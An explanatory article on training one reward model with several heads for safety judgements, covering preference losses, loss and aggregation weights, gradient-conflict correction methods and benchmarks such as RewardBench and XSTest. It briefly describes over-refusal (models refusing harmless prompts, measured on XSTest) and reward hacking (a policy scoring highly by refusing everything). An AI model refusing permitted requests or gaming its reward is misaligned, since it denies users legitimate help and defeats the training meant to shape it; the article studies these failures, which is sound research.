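# Training one reward model for several safety judgements

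## How one reward model learns several safety judgements

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. The scores are meant to predict which response people or a written rule would prefer. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew from this observation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

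Many developers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last step. PPO samples responses from the language model, scores them, and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely, while limiting how far each update can go. An added penalty, the KL divergence, grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those at the start of training. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the language model's weights. It generates n responses to a prompt and selects the one with the highest reward score.

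Both methods use the score without checking whether it is accurate. If a reward model overrates some kind of answer, optimisation will produce more of that kind of answer, a failure known as reward hacking. In safety work, the obvious case is a reward model that scores any refusal highly, since a language model can then get high scores by refusing everything.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

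A reward model is usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one.

The reward model starts as a pretrained language model. Its layers, called the backbone, turn the prompt and response into a vector, and a small output layer, called the head, converts that vector into a score. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the head is a single linear layer applied to the vector at the last token of the text. If that vector has 4,096 entries, the head has about 4,096 weights, compared with billions in a large backbone. Nearly everything the reward model can detect in a text therefore depends on the backbone.

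Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other one. The Bradley–Terry loss expresses this as

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ the score of the rejected one. The sigmoid function σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the model scores the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.82 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.18 for the correctly ordered one.

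The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean that a response is safe. Even when both responses in a pair are dangerous, the loss is lower if the model gives the less dangerous one a higher score.

Regression on attribute ratings avoids this gap. Annotators or a strong language model rate each response separately on named attributes, such as correctness or verbosity, and the reward model learns to reproduce the ratings. Its loss is the squared error summed over the attributes. If the ratings are 4 and 1 and the model outputs 3.5 and 2, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry training as the most popular choice and regression as less explored,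 although regression models have led RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, several times.

### Which judgements, and where they disagree

Helpfulness is about whether a response serves the user's request, harmlessness about whether it might harm the user or anyone else, and honesty about whether its claims are accurate. BigBench HHH Alignment, an evaluation used in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), is built around these established categories and sorts its cases into helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, harmlessness, and other.

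Refusal needs its own judgement because declining a request is right for some prompts and wrong for others. Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request or a reward model gives such a refusal the better score.

Developers can also divide safety into much narrower rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, use ten rules drawn from a pool of 100, and rate each response under each rule. The rules cover areas such as privacy and confidentiality, toxic and harmful language, and discrimination. Rules may also vary with the product. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, point out that a response fit for a creative writing assistant could break compliance rules in financial services. They include the written policy in the reward model's input, so the same response can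 be acceptable under one policy but not another.

These judgements often agree. For example, a rude, false and useless answer fails on all of them. But they can conflict, as in the example that opens *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). A user makes a request concerning email, and one candidate response gives the information while the other refuses. Specialist models, each trained on a single judgement, disagree about which response is better. The harmlessness specialist prefers the refusal, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as the model treating the request as a privacy violation. The helpfulness specialist prefers the informative response. A model trained on both kinds of data also prefers the informative response, but scores it lower than the helpfulness specialist does.

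Some datasets record such disagreements. BeaverTails, which *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses as a test bed, separately labels which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmless. When different responses get the two labels, a reward model with a single score cannot match both.

### Three ways to share a network

The simplest approach is to pool the preference pairs and train one reward model on all of them. Tanwar and Atanasova train a mixed model of this kind on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The loss has the same form for every pair, and the model gets no separate signal of which judgement produced a label, so it has to predict from the text alone whether a refusal should score high or low.

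A multi-head model has one shared backbone and a separate head for each judgement. Li and colleagues attach one output per safety rule and train them all by regression on the ratings. The heads can also use different kinds of loss. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which one head learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss and another learns attribute ratings through regression. The two heads can train on different prompts and responses, which is useful because few datasets have every label for every response.

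The remaining arrangement trains one output with several losses. The model of Jiang and colleagues keeps the ordinary vocabulary output of a language model and uses the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". A classification loss raises the probability of the correct word. A ranking loss of the Bradley–Terry form compares the log of the ratio between the two probabilities for the same conversation under a strict and a lenient wording of a guideline. The same two probabilities therefore have to provide both a correct label and a graded score.

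All three fit one formula. In the notation of *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024), slightly adapted, the joint loss for m judgements is

L = α₁ℓ₁(θ, φ₁) + α₂ℓ₂(θ, φ₂) + … + αₘℓₘ(θ, φₘ).

θ stands for the weights of the backbone, φ₁ for the weights of the first head, and ℓ₁ for the first judgement's loss. Each α is a loss weight, the factor that multiplies a judgement's loss. Developers may fix the loss weights before training or let an algorithm adjust them during training.

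A gradient is the list of derivatives that tells the optimiser which way to move each weight. The harmlessness head appears only in the harmlessness loss, so the derivative of every other loss with respect to that head is zero, and the head receives a gradient from its own loss alone. The backbone appears in every term. Its gradient is the weighted sum

α₁ ∂ℓ₁/∂θ + α₂ ∂ℓ₂/∂θ + … + αₘ ∂ℓₘ/∂θ,

a division of labour that *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning* (2022) describes for shared networks in general.

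Take a single weight in the backbone. Suppose the harmlessness loss gives it a gradient of +0.6 and the helpfulness loss one of −0.4. With loss weights of 0.5 each, the sum is +0.1, and the optimiser lowers the weight a little. With 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.7 for helpfulness the sum is −0.1, and the optimiser raises it. The same data have now moved the backbone in the opposite direction. (When this opposition holds across the shared weights taken together, the two losses are in gradient conflict.)

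| Arrangement | What comes out | Gradients reaching the backbone | Gradients reaching an output layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | One score | From every judgement | From every judgement | Mixed model of Tanwar and Atanasova |
| Several heads | One score per judgement | From every judgement | From that head's judgement only | Ten safety rules of Li and colleagues |
| Several losses on one output | One label with a graded score | From every loss | From every loss | Safety policy model of Jiang and colleagues |

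A mixed model also has loss weights, even if nobody chose them. When the loss is an average over all pairs, each judgement's weight is its share of the data. For example, 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 10,000 harmlessness pairs give loss weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

Explicit loss weights can mislead in a different way, because losses come in different units. Zhang and colleagues add their Bradley–Terry loss and their regression loss without any extra factor, but this does not guarantee that the two have equal influence. On a five-point scale, a rating error of two points adds 4 to the loss, while a preference pair whose two responses the model scores equally adds 0.69. Jiang and colleagues set a factor of 0.1 to balance classification against ranking, but that factor is a poor guide to their relative importance without the typical size of each loss.

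### Loss weights and aggregation weights

PPO and best-of-n sampling need one number per response, but a multi-head model produces several scores, which have to be combined. The factors that multiply the finished scores are called aggregation weights. Li and colleagues use a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. After collecting the ratings, they compute the weights from how spread out the ratings are under each rule, which requires no further training.

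In the email example, a two-head model might score the refusal 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and the informative answer 0.6 and 0.9. With aggregation weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, the refusal scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.66. With equal weights, the answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.55. A developer can change this balance immediately because the aggregation weights are applied outside the network, whereas changing the loss weights requires training the model again. A mixed model doesn't allow this adjustment because its single score already combines the two judgements in a fixed balance.

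Aggregation cannot correct the judgements of a head that has learned badly. The combined score also depends on the range of each head's scores. A head whose scores spread over ten points will dominate one whose scores spread over one point, unless the weights compensate. Li and colleagues define all their rule scores between 0 and 1, which removes the most basic form of this problem.

A head's loss weight affects the reward model even when aggregation leaves that head out. Zhang and colleagues found that their preference head alone guided optimisation about as well as the average of both heads. The attribute head had an aggregation weight of zero in that test, but its loss had already changed the backbone that feeds the preference head.

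Scores can be combined without adding them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) scores helpfulness and safety separately and combines the scores so that plainly unsafe content earns zero, however helpful it is. Jiang and colleagues multiply their safety reward by the score of a separate helpfulness model. With a weighted sum, a very helpful response can make up for a low safety score. Multiplying the scores prevents this, at least when the safety score is close to zero.

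### Why developers share, and why they hesitate

The most immediate reason to share a backbone is to save computation. Nearly all the computation happens in the backbone, so ten heads on one backbone take little more time than one, while ten separate reward models need ten passes over the text. RLHF scores every sampled response, so the extra passes add up. Zhang and colleagues identify two drawbacks of running a preference model and an attribute model side by side. It requires a second pass, and the weaker model worsens the combined score.

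Another reason to share a model is that it can make better use of detailed attribute ratings, which are harder to collect than a simple choice between two responses. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), which applies multi-task learning to travel data, gives the standard argument that a shared network needs fewer labelled examples for each task when the tasks are related. Much of what a reward model has to detect is plausibly common to several judgements. For example, a backbone that can tell a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon is useful for judging harmlessness, refusal and several individual rules. When training on one judgement improves another in this way, the gain is called positive transfer.

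The argument depends mostly on the condition "when tasks are related", which safety judgements satisfy unevenly. A polite refusal is evidence of a good response when the request is dangerous and of a bad response when it is harmless. A backbone that detects the refusal but not the danger of the request will improve one judgement and worsen the other. Interference is this kind of loss on one judgement, caused by training another on the same weights. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026), a study of cold-hardiness modelling, makes the same trade-off, accepting a greater risk of interference to save memory and computation.

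Results differ on whether joint training helps reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova report that their mixed models often did worse than the specialists, while Zhang and colleagues report that joint training improved both heads of their model. Their mathematical argument for part of that improvement assumes that the combined attribute ratings rise with the preference score, which is reasonable for qualities such as correctness and coherence. That assumption is less likely to hold in a dataset full of cases like the email request, where the more harmless response is the less helpful one.

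## How judgements interfere through shared weights, and what loss weighting can do

A case like the email request can harm a shared reward model in two ways. If the model outputs a single score, the labels contradict each other. If it has a separate head for each judgement, each head can fit its own labels, but the two losses may still push the backbone's weights in opposite directions. Loss weighting and gradient correction mostly address the second problem. They cannot make contradictory labels agree, so a developer needs to know which problem a model has.

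### Contradictory labels on one score

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times, and a share p of their labels favours A. Let m be the margin, meaning the score of A minus the score of B. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

This loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, which gives a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). With three labels for A to every one for B, the best margin is 1.10, and with an even split it is 0. However large the backbone is, the loss cannot fall below 0.56 for the 3-to-1 split or 0.69 for the even one.

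A mixed model learns the same scores whether the annotators made mistakes or answered different questions. If the email pair has three helpfulness labels for the informative answer and one harmlessness label for the refusal, the model learns a mild preference for the answer, with a margin of 1.10. That margin depends on the number of labels of each kind, not on how helpful or harmful the answer is. Multiplying the harmlessness loss by 3 would balance the labels and bring the margin to 0. Loss weights can therefore move the score towards either judgement, but they can't make a single score rank the answer above the refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

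Pairs like this can make up most of a dataset. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* uses 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair has one label for the better summary and another for the more concise one, which is the shorter of the two. In 60% of the pairs, the labels favor different summaries. If a developer trained one score on both labels with equal weight, the best margin on each of these conflicting pairs would be 0.

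A mixed model can avoid conflict between judgements when the text reveals which judgement produced the label. If harmlessness labels come mainly with dangerous requests and helpfulness labels with ordinary ones, the model can learn to favour refusals only for dangerous requests. This doesn't work for a pair that carries both labels.

### Competition for the backbone

Separate heads remove the contradiction, though training still has to find a solution that fits both judgements. On the email pair, the helpfulness head can give the answer a much higher score than the refusal, while the harmlessness head gives it a much lower one. But both heads take the same vector from the backbone as input. The harmlessness loss falls if the refusal's vector moves in the direction of the harmlessness head's weights, and the helpfulness loss falls if that vector moves away from the helpfulness head's weights.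 These movements oppose each other when the two heads have similar weights, but the backbone can make both at once when the weights are perpendicular.

Suppose a backbone has only two weights, and at one training step the harmlessness loss has the gradient g₁ = (3, 1) and the helpfulness loss has the gradient g₂ = (−2, 1). The gradients have opposite signs for the first weight and the same sign for the second. Their inner product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, which is negative, so the two losses are in gradient conflict. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients, √10 and √5, gives a cosine of −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

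The optimiser subtracts a small multiple of a combined gradient u from the weights. To a first approximation, each judgement's loss then falls by that multiple times the inner product of its own gradient with u. We call this inner product the judgement's gain. With equal loss weights, u is the sum of the two judgements' gradients, g₁ + g₂ = (1, 2). The gain is 5 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, so to first order the step doesn't change the helpfulness loss.

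If the loss weight of harmlessness stays at 1 and the loss weight of helpfulness is w, the combined gradient becomes (3 − 2w, 1 + w). The gain is then 10 − 5w for harmlessness and 5w − 5 for helpfulness. Both are positive only if w is between 1 and 2. Below 1 the step makes helpfulness worse, and above 2 it makes harmlessness worse.

The width of this range depends only on the cosine. For any two conflicting gradients, the upper limit divided by the lower limit is 1 / cosine², which is 2 here. At a cosine of −0.1, the limits differ by a factor of 100, and almost any sensible loss weight improves both losses. At −0.95, they differ by a factor of only 1.11, so a developer would need to set the weight almost exactly. At −1, the gradients are exactly opposed and no choice of weights improves both losses. This happens when a single score is trained on one pair with opposite labels.

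Gradient conflict alone also doesn't establish interference. The gradients change with every batch, so a loss weight that suits one batch may not suit the next. Two judgements may conflict on many batches, yet the model may still learn both well because later steps can make up for earlier ones. To show interference, a researcher has to compare the finished model with a specialist trained on only one of the judgements.

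In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and general chat together, and computed each domain's gradient during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gradients often conflicted and differed in length, and the amount of conflict varied across the network. Models trained on the mixture also scored below the best specialist in each domain. This is evidence that the mechanism operates in large language models, but maths and chat are not safety judgements, and the models were policies, which are trained to produce responses. A reward model may behave differently. Tanwar and Atanasova look for a different kind of evidence, neurons inside reward models that helpfulness and harmlessness share.

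### Letting the losses set their own weights

A developer can pick w by hand, as Anthropic did in its early experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness data, or let a rule adjust it during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed one such rule, uncertainty weighting, in 2018. It gives each loss ℓ a trainable noise level s and minimises the sum of

ℓ / (2s²) + log s

over all the losses. A large s reduces the influence of a loss, while the term log s stops the optimiser from making every s enormous. For a given loss value, the best choice is s² = ℓ, so the loss weight settles near 1 / (2ℓ). A judgement with a loss of 0.20 gets a weight of 2.5, and one with a loss of 0.69 gets 0.72.

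Giving a high-loss judgement less weight is sensible when the loss comes from careless labelling. In safety data, a high loss may instead come from borderline requests on which annotators disagree, or from a judgement that is hard to learn, and the rule then reduces the weight of the judgement that most needs training. The rule also does not account for gradient directions. If helpfulness has a loss of 0.20 and harmlessness a loss of 0.69, the relative weight w is about 3.5. This is well outside the range of 1 to 2 in the example, so the step would make harmlessness worse.

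GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues also published in 2018, uses the lengths of the gradients to adjust the loss weights so that the model learns the judgements at similar speeds. If one loss has fallen proportionally less than the others since the start of training, GradNorm sets a longer target length for its weighted gradient. If all the losses have fallen by the same proportion, the target lengths are equal. In the example, equal target lengths give loss weights of 0.83 for harmlessness and 1.17 for helpfulness, a ratio of 1.41, and both judgements improve.

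If the gradients of two losses have equal length, their sum never has a negative inner product with either, so a small enough step against that sum does not increase either loss. Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026), in *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients*, write that rescaling methods such as GradNorm cannot resolve gradient conflicts because they leave the direction of each gradient unchanged. Rescaling does leave those directions unchanged, but the combined step can still improve both losses. This is no longer guaranteed when GradNorm sets unequal target lengths or when there are three or more losses.

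### Correcting the combined gradient

Other methods compare the gradients directly and build a step from them. The oldest of the three best-known ones is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun applied to multi-task learning in 2018. MGDA gives each loss's gradient a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest combination is zero, no small step can improve every loss, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction to the combined gradient lowers every loss.

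MGDA gives g₁ and g₂ weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the update is (0, 1). The opposing changes to the model's first weight cancel out, and each judgement has a gain of 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA produces equal gains whenever every loss has a positive weight. They consider this a drawback, because a judgement that is almost fully learned can slow progress on one that is far from learned. Suppose the helpfulness gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, (−0.2, 0.1), while the harmlessness gradient stays the same. MGDA now puts 95% of the weight on helpfulness, and the gain of each judgement drops from 1 to about 0.02.

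Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before applying MGDA. They tested this by using PPO to train Mistral-7B against separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. Compared with plain MGDA, dividing by the length raised the average harmlessness score on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset from 5.94 to 7.92 and the helpfulness score from 7.34 to 7.48. The reward models were already trained and stayed fixed, so the result concerns training a policy on two rewards.

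PCGrad, from Yu and colleagues (2020), changes the gradients only when they conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

PCGrad's update is the sum of the two projected gradients, (0.5, 3.5), which gives a gain of 5 for harmlessness and 2.5 for helpfulness. Adding 1.5g₁ and 2g₂ gives the same update, so in this example PCGrad is equivalent to using a loss weight of 4/3 for helpfulness and a step 1.5 times as large.

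Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches near the average gradient for the update that makes the smallest gain on any judgement as large as possible. The update must lie within c times the average gradient's length of that gradient, where the developer sets c between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the method is ordinary averaging. In the example, the average gradient is (0.5, 1). With c = 0.2 the update becomes (0.3, 1.1), with gains of 2 and 0.5. With c = 0.5 it becomes (0, 1.25), which has the same direction as the MGDA update.

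| Rule | Loss weight of helpfulness when harmlessness has 1 | Update | Gain for harmlessness | Gain for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss weights | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.2 | 1.2 | (0.3, 1.1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | 1.33 | (0.5, 3.5) | 5 | 2.5 |
| GradNorm, equal learning speeds | 1.41 | (0.14, 2.00) | 2.43 | 1.72 |
| MGDA | 1.5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 1.5 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

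The gains in different rows are not directly comparable, because a developer can lengthen any update by raising the learning rate. The ratio between the two gains within each row is more informative. It depends only on the loss weight in the second column, so for two judgements each of these methods amounts to choosing a new loss weight at every step. None of them helps with the email pair on a single score, because the gradients are exactly opposite and both PCGrad projections and the MGDA update are zero.

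### Large gradients and more than two judgements

The gains of 5 and 2.5 under PCGrad are in the same ratio as the squared lengths of the two gradients, 10 and 5. Menon and colleagues prove that this always holds for two conflicting losses. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, the step reduces its loss a hundred times as much. PCGrad still improves both judgements, but the developer has to keep the learning rate small enough for the larger gradient, so the other judgement improves little.

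When a reward model adds a regression loss to a Bradley–Terry loss, the difference in units alone can make one gradient much longer than the other. PCGrad would carry this arbitrary ratio of lengths into the update and square it.

Menon and colleagues propose dividing each projected gradient by its length before adding them. Each judgement's gain is then proportional to the length of its projected gradient, which in the example is 2.24 for harmlessness and 1.58 for helpfulness. They tested the change on neural networks that solve equations from physics, and the results were mixed even within one problem. For one network design on a wave equation, the relative error in the first region was 1.08 without any correction, 0.46 with PCGrad and 0.13 with the normalised version. For another design on the same equation, the error was 0.08 with PCGrad and 0.16 with the normalised version.

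PCGrad has a more serious weakness with three or more judgements. Suppose the gradients for harmlessness, helpfulness and refusal all conflict with one another. PCGrad first removes the part of the harmlessness gradient that opposes helpfulness. If the result still opposes refusal, PCGrad then adds a positive multiple of the refusal gradient. But the refusal gradient opposes helpfulness, so this brings back some of the conflict that the first step removed. PCGrad goes through the other judgements in random order, so the outcome also depends on chance.

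Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, compare eleven ways of combining gradients and confirm that PCGrad is guaranteed to avoid conflict only with one or two losses. CAGrad also lacks this guarantee for an arbitrary number of losses, while MGDA has it. Their own method, UPGrad, moves each gradient to the nearest update that would raise none of the losses, then averages the results. With two judgements, this is half the PCGrad update, or (0.25, 1.75) in the example. With more, UPGrad is still guaranteed to avoid conflict, unlike PCGrad. For smooth convex losses, and under some further conditions, they also prove that UPGrad reaches the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no loss can fall without another rising. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the proof doesn't cover a reward model.

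Their experiments used small image classifiers trained on 1,024 images, with each image in a batch of 32 treated as a separate objective. On satellite photographs from the EuroSAT dataset, a plain average of the gradients gave a test accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 73.0% for UPGrad and 59.3% for PCGrad. PCGrad was worse than the plain average on five of the six datasets, and MGDA and CAGrad were worse on all six. Thirty-two images from one task don't represent ten safety rules well, but the results show that correcting gradient conflicts can lead to lower accuracy than leaving them uncorrected.

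Correction also uses more memory. Ordinary training adds the losses and computes one gradient, whereas these methods need a gradient for each judgement. For a backbone with 7 billion weights and ten heads, storing ten gradients at two bytes per number would take 140 GB. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the gradients of the last layer. Quinton and Rey point out that many of the methods need only the inner products between gradients, of which there are 55 for ten judgements. They compute these without storing the full gradients, which cut memory use in their image experiments by 87% to 93%.

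### The case for fixed weights

Correction with two judgements comes down to choosing a loss weight, so a developer might be able to choose a good one at the start. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argue for the simplest option, which is to add the losses with equal weights. Combined with standard techniques for regularising and stabilising training, this matched or beat the specialised methods in their supervised and reinforcement learning tests. They suggest that much of the benefit of gradient correction comes from an accidental regularising effect, which developers can get with less computation.

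Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* by tuning the loss weights. In their language and vision experiments, the specialised methods did no better than a weighted sum. They argue that earlier papers found an advantage largely by comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned weighted sum.

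The objection is strongest for a reward model with two judgements, because there is only one ratio to tune. A developer can train five models with five different ratios and keep the best. With ten judgements there are nine ratios, and trying every combination of five values for each would take almost two million training runs. Nobody would search that thoroughly, but because the number of combinations grows so quickly, a rule that sets the weights during training becomes more attractive as judgements are added.

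Defenders of gradient methods can also reply that weighted sums have a limited ability to find balanced trade-offs. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hu and colleagues showing this. Suppose training could produce three models. The first has a harmlessness loss of 0.2 and a helpfulness loss of 1.0, the second has these values reversed, and the third has a loss of 0.65 on both. None of the three is better than another on both judgements. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided models has a weighted loss of 0.6 or less. The balanced model always has 0.65, so minimising a weighted sum never selects it. MGDA could in principle stop at the balanced model, but it gives the developer no control over which trade-off it finds.

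Only experiments can show how often real reward models have trade-offs of this shape, and the argument doesn't apply to every correction method. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* proves that any point where a modified version of CAGrad settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. Gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum could stop at the same point, so the modified method doesn't add a class of solutions that fixed weights rule out. It may still take a better route or reach a better stationary point, and training usually ends before either method has settled.

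Menon and colleagues fixed their loss weights in advance instead of tuning each one, and found large improvements from gradient correction. This is a good reason to use correction when tuning is impractical. It does not refute Xin and colleagues' claim, which is about tuned weights.

### What happened with language models

The 2026 experiments on language models are closer to reward modelling, but they all train policies, not reward models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* is mathematically the closest. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. In place of a reward score, DPO uses the log of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. Each objective has its own preference labels and its own loss, much as in a multi-head reward model, although here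 the weights are trained to write responses as well as to rank them.

The method, called RACO, replaces CAGrad's average gradient with a weighted sum that uses the developer's weights. It also limits the correction, which CAGrad builds from a mixture of the gradients, by capping each objective's share of the mixture at the developer's weight for that objective.

In the running example with equal weights of 0.5 and c = 0.8, plain CAGrad builds the correction from 27% harmlessness and 73% helpfulness, and both judgements have a gain of 1.74. RACO clips the 73% to 50% and rescales the correction to its former length. The gain then rises to 2.67 for harmlessness and falls to 1.33 for helpfulness. The weighted loss falls by 2.0 instead of 1.74, which is consistent with a theorem in the paper that clipping can speed up progress on the weighted loss.

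The main comparison is between RACO and DPO on a fixed weighted sum, at five settings of the weights. On the Reddit summaries, when the weights were unequal, the fixed-weight method generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best trade-off curve for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is a direct reply to the critics, since the baseline was tested at several weights. However, RACO had an extra setting to tune, c, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model.

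The safety results are less clear. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won more than half of the comparisons in every case. At lower helpfulness weights, some of its win rates fell below 50%, the lowest being about 43%. The paper attributes this to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A developer who put 80% of the weight on harmlessness might not want that trade.

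Cai and colleagues apply PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block or the feed-forward block of one layer, so that a conflict in one module does not alter the update in another where the gradients agree. If each of the two weights in the example is treated as a module, the gradients for the first weight are 3 and −2, which have opposite signs, so PCGrad projects both to zero. The gradients for the second weight are 1 and 1, so PCGrad leaves them unchanged. The update is (0, 2), and each judgement has a gain of 2.

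They compared this modular version with ordinary PCGrad, applied to the whole gradient, and with naive mixing, which makes no corrections. The scores are averages over benchmarks of maths, chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model and training domains | Naive mixing | PCGrad on the whole gradient | PCGrad per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
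| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths, chat and instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, almost all the improvement comes from PCGrad, and the division into modules adds 0.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. With three domains, the modular version adds 2.3 points. These figures are averages, and some of the underlying results are uneven. For Llama with two domains, the modular version raised the chat score from 23.4 to 32.8 but lowered the maths score from 34.1 to 33.5. Even if each update harms neither loss to first order, one benchmark can still be worse after hundreds of updates.

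Cai and colleagues varied the data mixture, which has much the same effect as changing the loss weights. Even with 90% maths data, the mixed Qwen model did worse at maths than the specialist. This suggests that changing the proportions is not enough to remove interference, but they tried only a few ratios, which is a coarser search than the tuning Xin and colleagues had in mind.

PCGrad and RACO try to improve all the objectives, but a developer may want to protect one of them. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to be safe while trying to preserve their ability in maths and coding. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, they project the safety gradient and leave the reasoning gradient unchanged. To a first approximation, the safety part of the update then cannot raise the reasoning loss.

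The protection covers only one judgement. If harmlessness is the protected judgement in the example, only the helpfulness gradient changes, to (−0.5, 1.5). Adding g₁ gives the update (2.5, 2.5), with a gain of 10 for harmlessness and −2.5 for helpfulness. This update makes helpfulness worse, whereas adding the original gradients would have left it unchanged to first order. Sun and colleagues reduce the equivalent harm to safety by choosing reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

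In an ablation, removing the protection lowered the score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 93.1 to 90.6 and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 33.7 to 32.5. Safety scores did not improve in return, so the method seems to do some good. But before any safety training, the 7-billion-weight model had scored 39.8 on LiveCodeBench. Most of the loss in coding therefore remained with the protection, even though the method rules out, to a first approximation, harm to reasoning at each step.

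## How these reward models are tested

A benchmark for reward models consists of prompts, each with two or more finished responses and a label for the best one. The reward model scores every response, and it gets a prompt right if the labelled response has the highest score. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often random scores would be right and how often the labelled response is a refusal.

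### Pairs, styles and lists

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each prompt has one better and one worse response, so random scores would rank the better one higher 50% of the time. The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the better response is a refusal. The prompts for these pairs are 136 questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive requests and 154 unsafe prompts from XSTest. The other 250 pairs use harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, and the better response is an answer.

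Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the *XSTest* prompts to find over-refusal in language models, not reward models. They wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. They made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will misjudge one of the two prompts.

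Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full refusals and partial ones, in which the model objects but still answers. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. A reward-model benchmark that offers only a refusal and an answer leaves out partial refusals.

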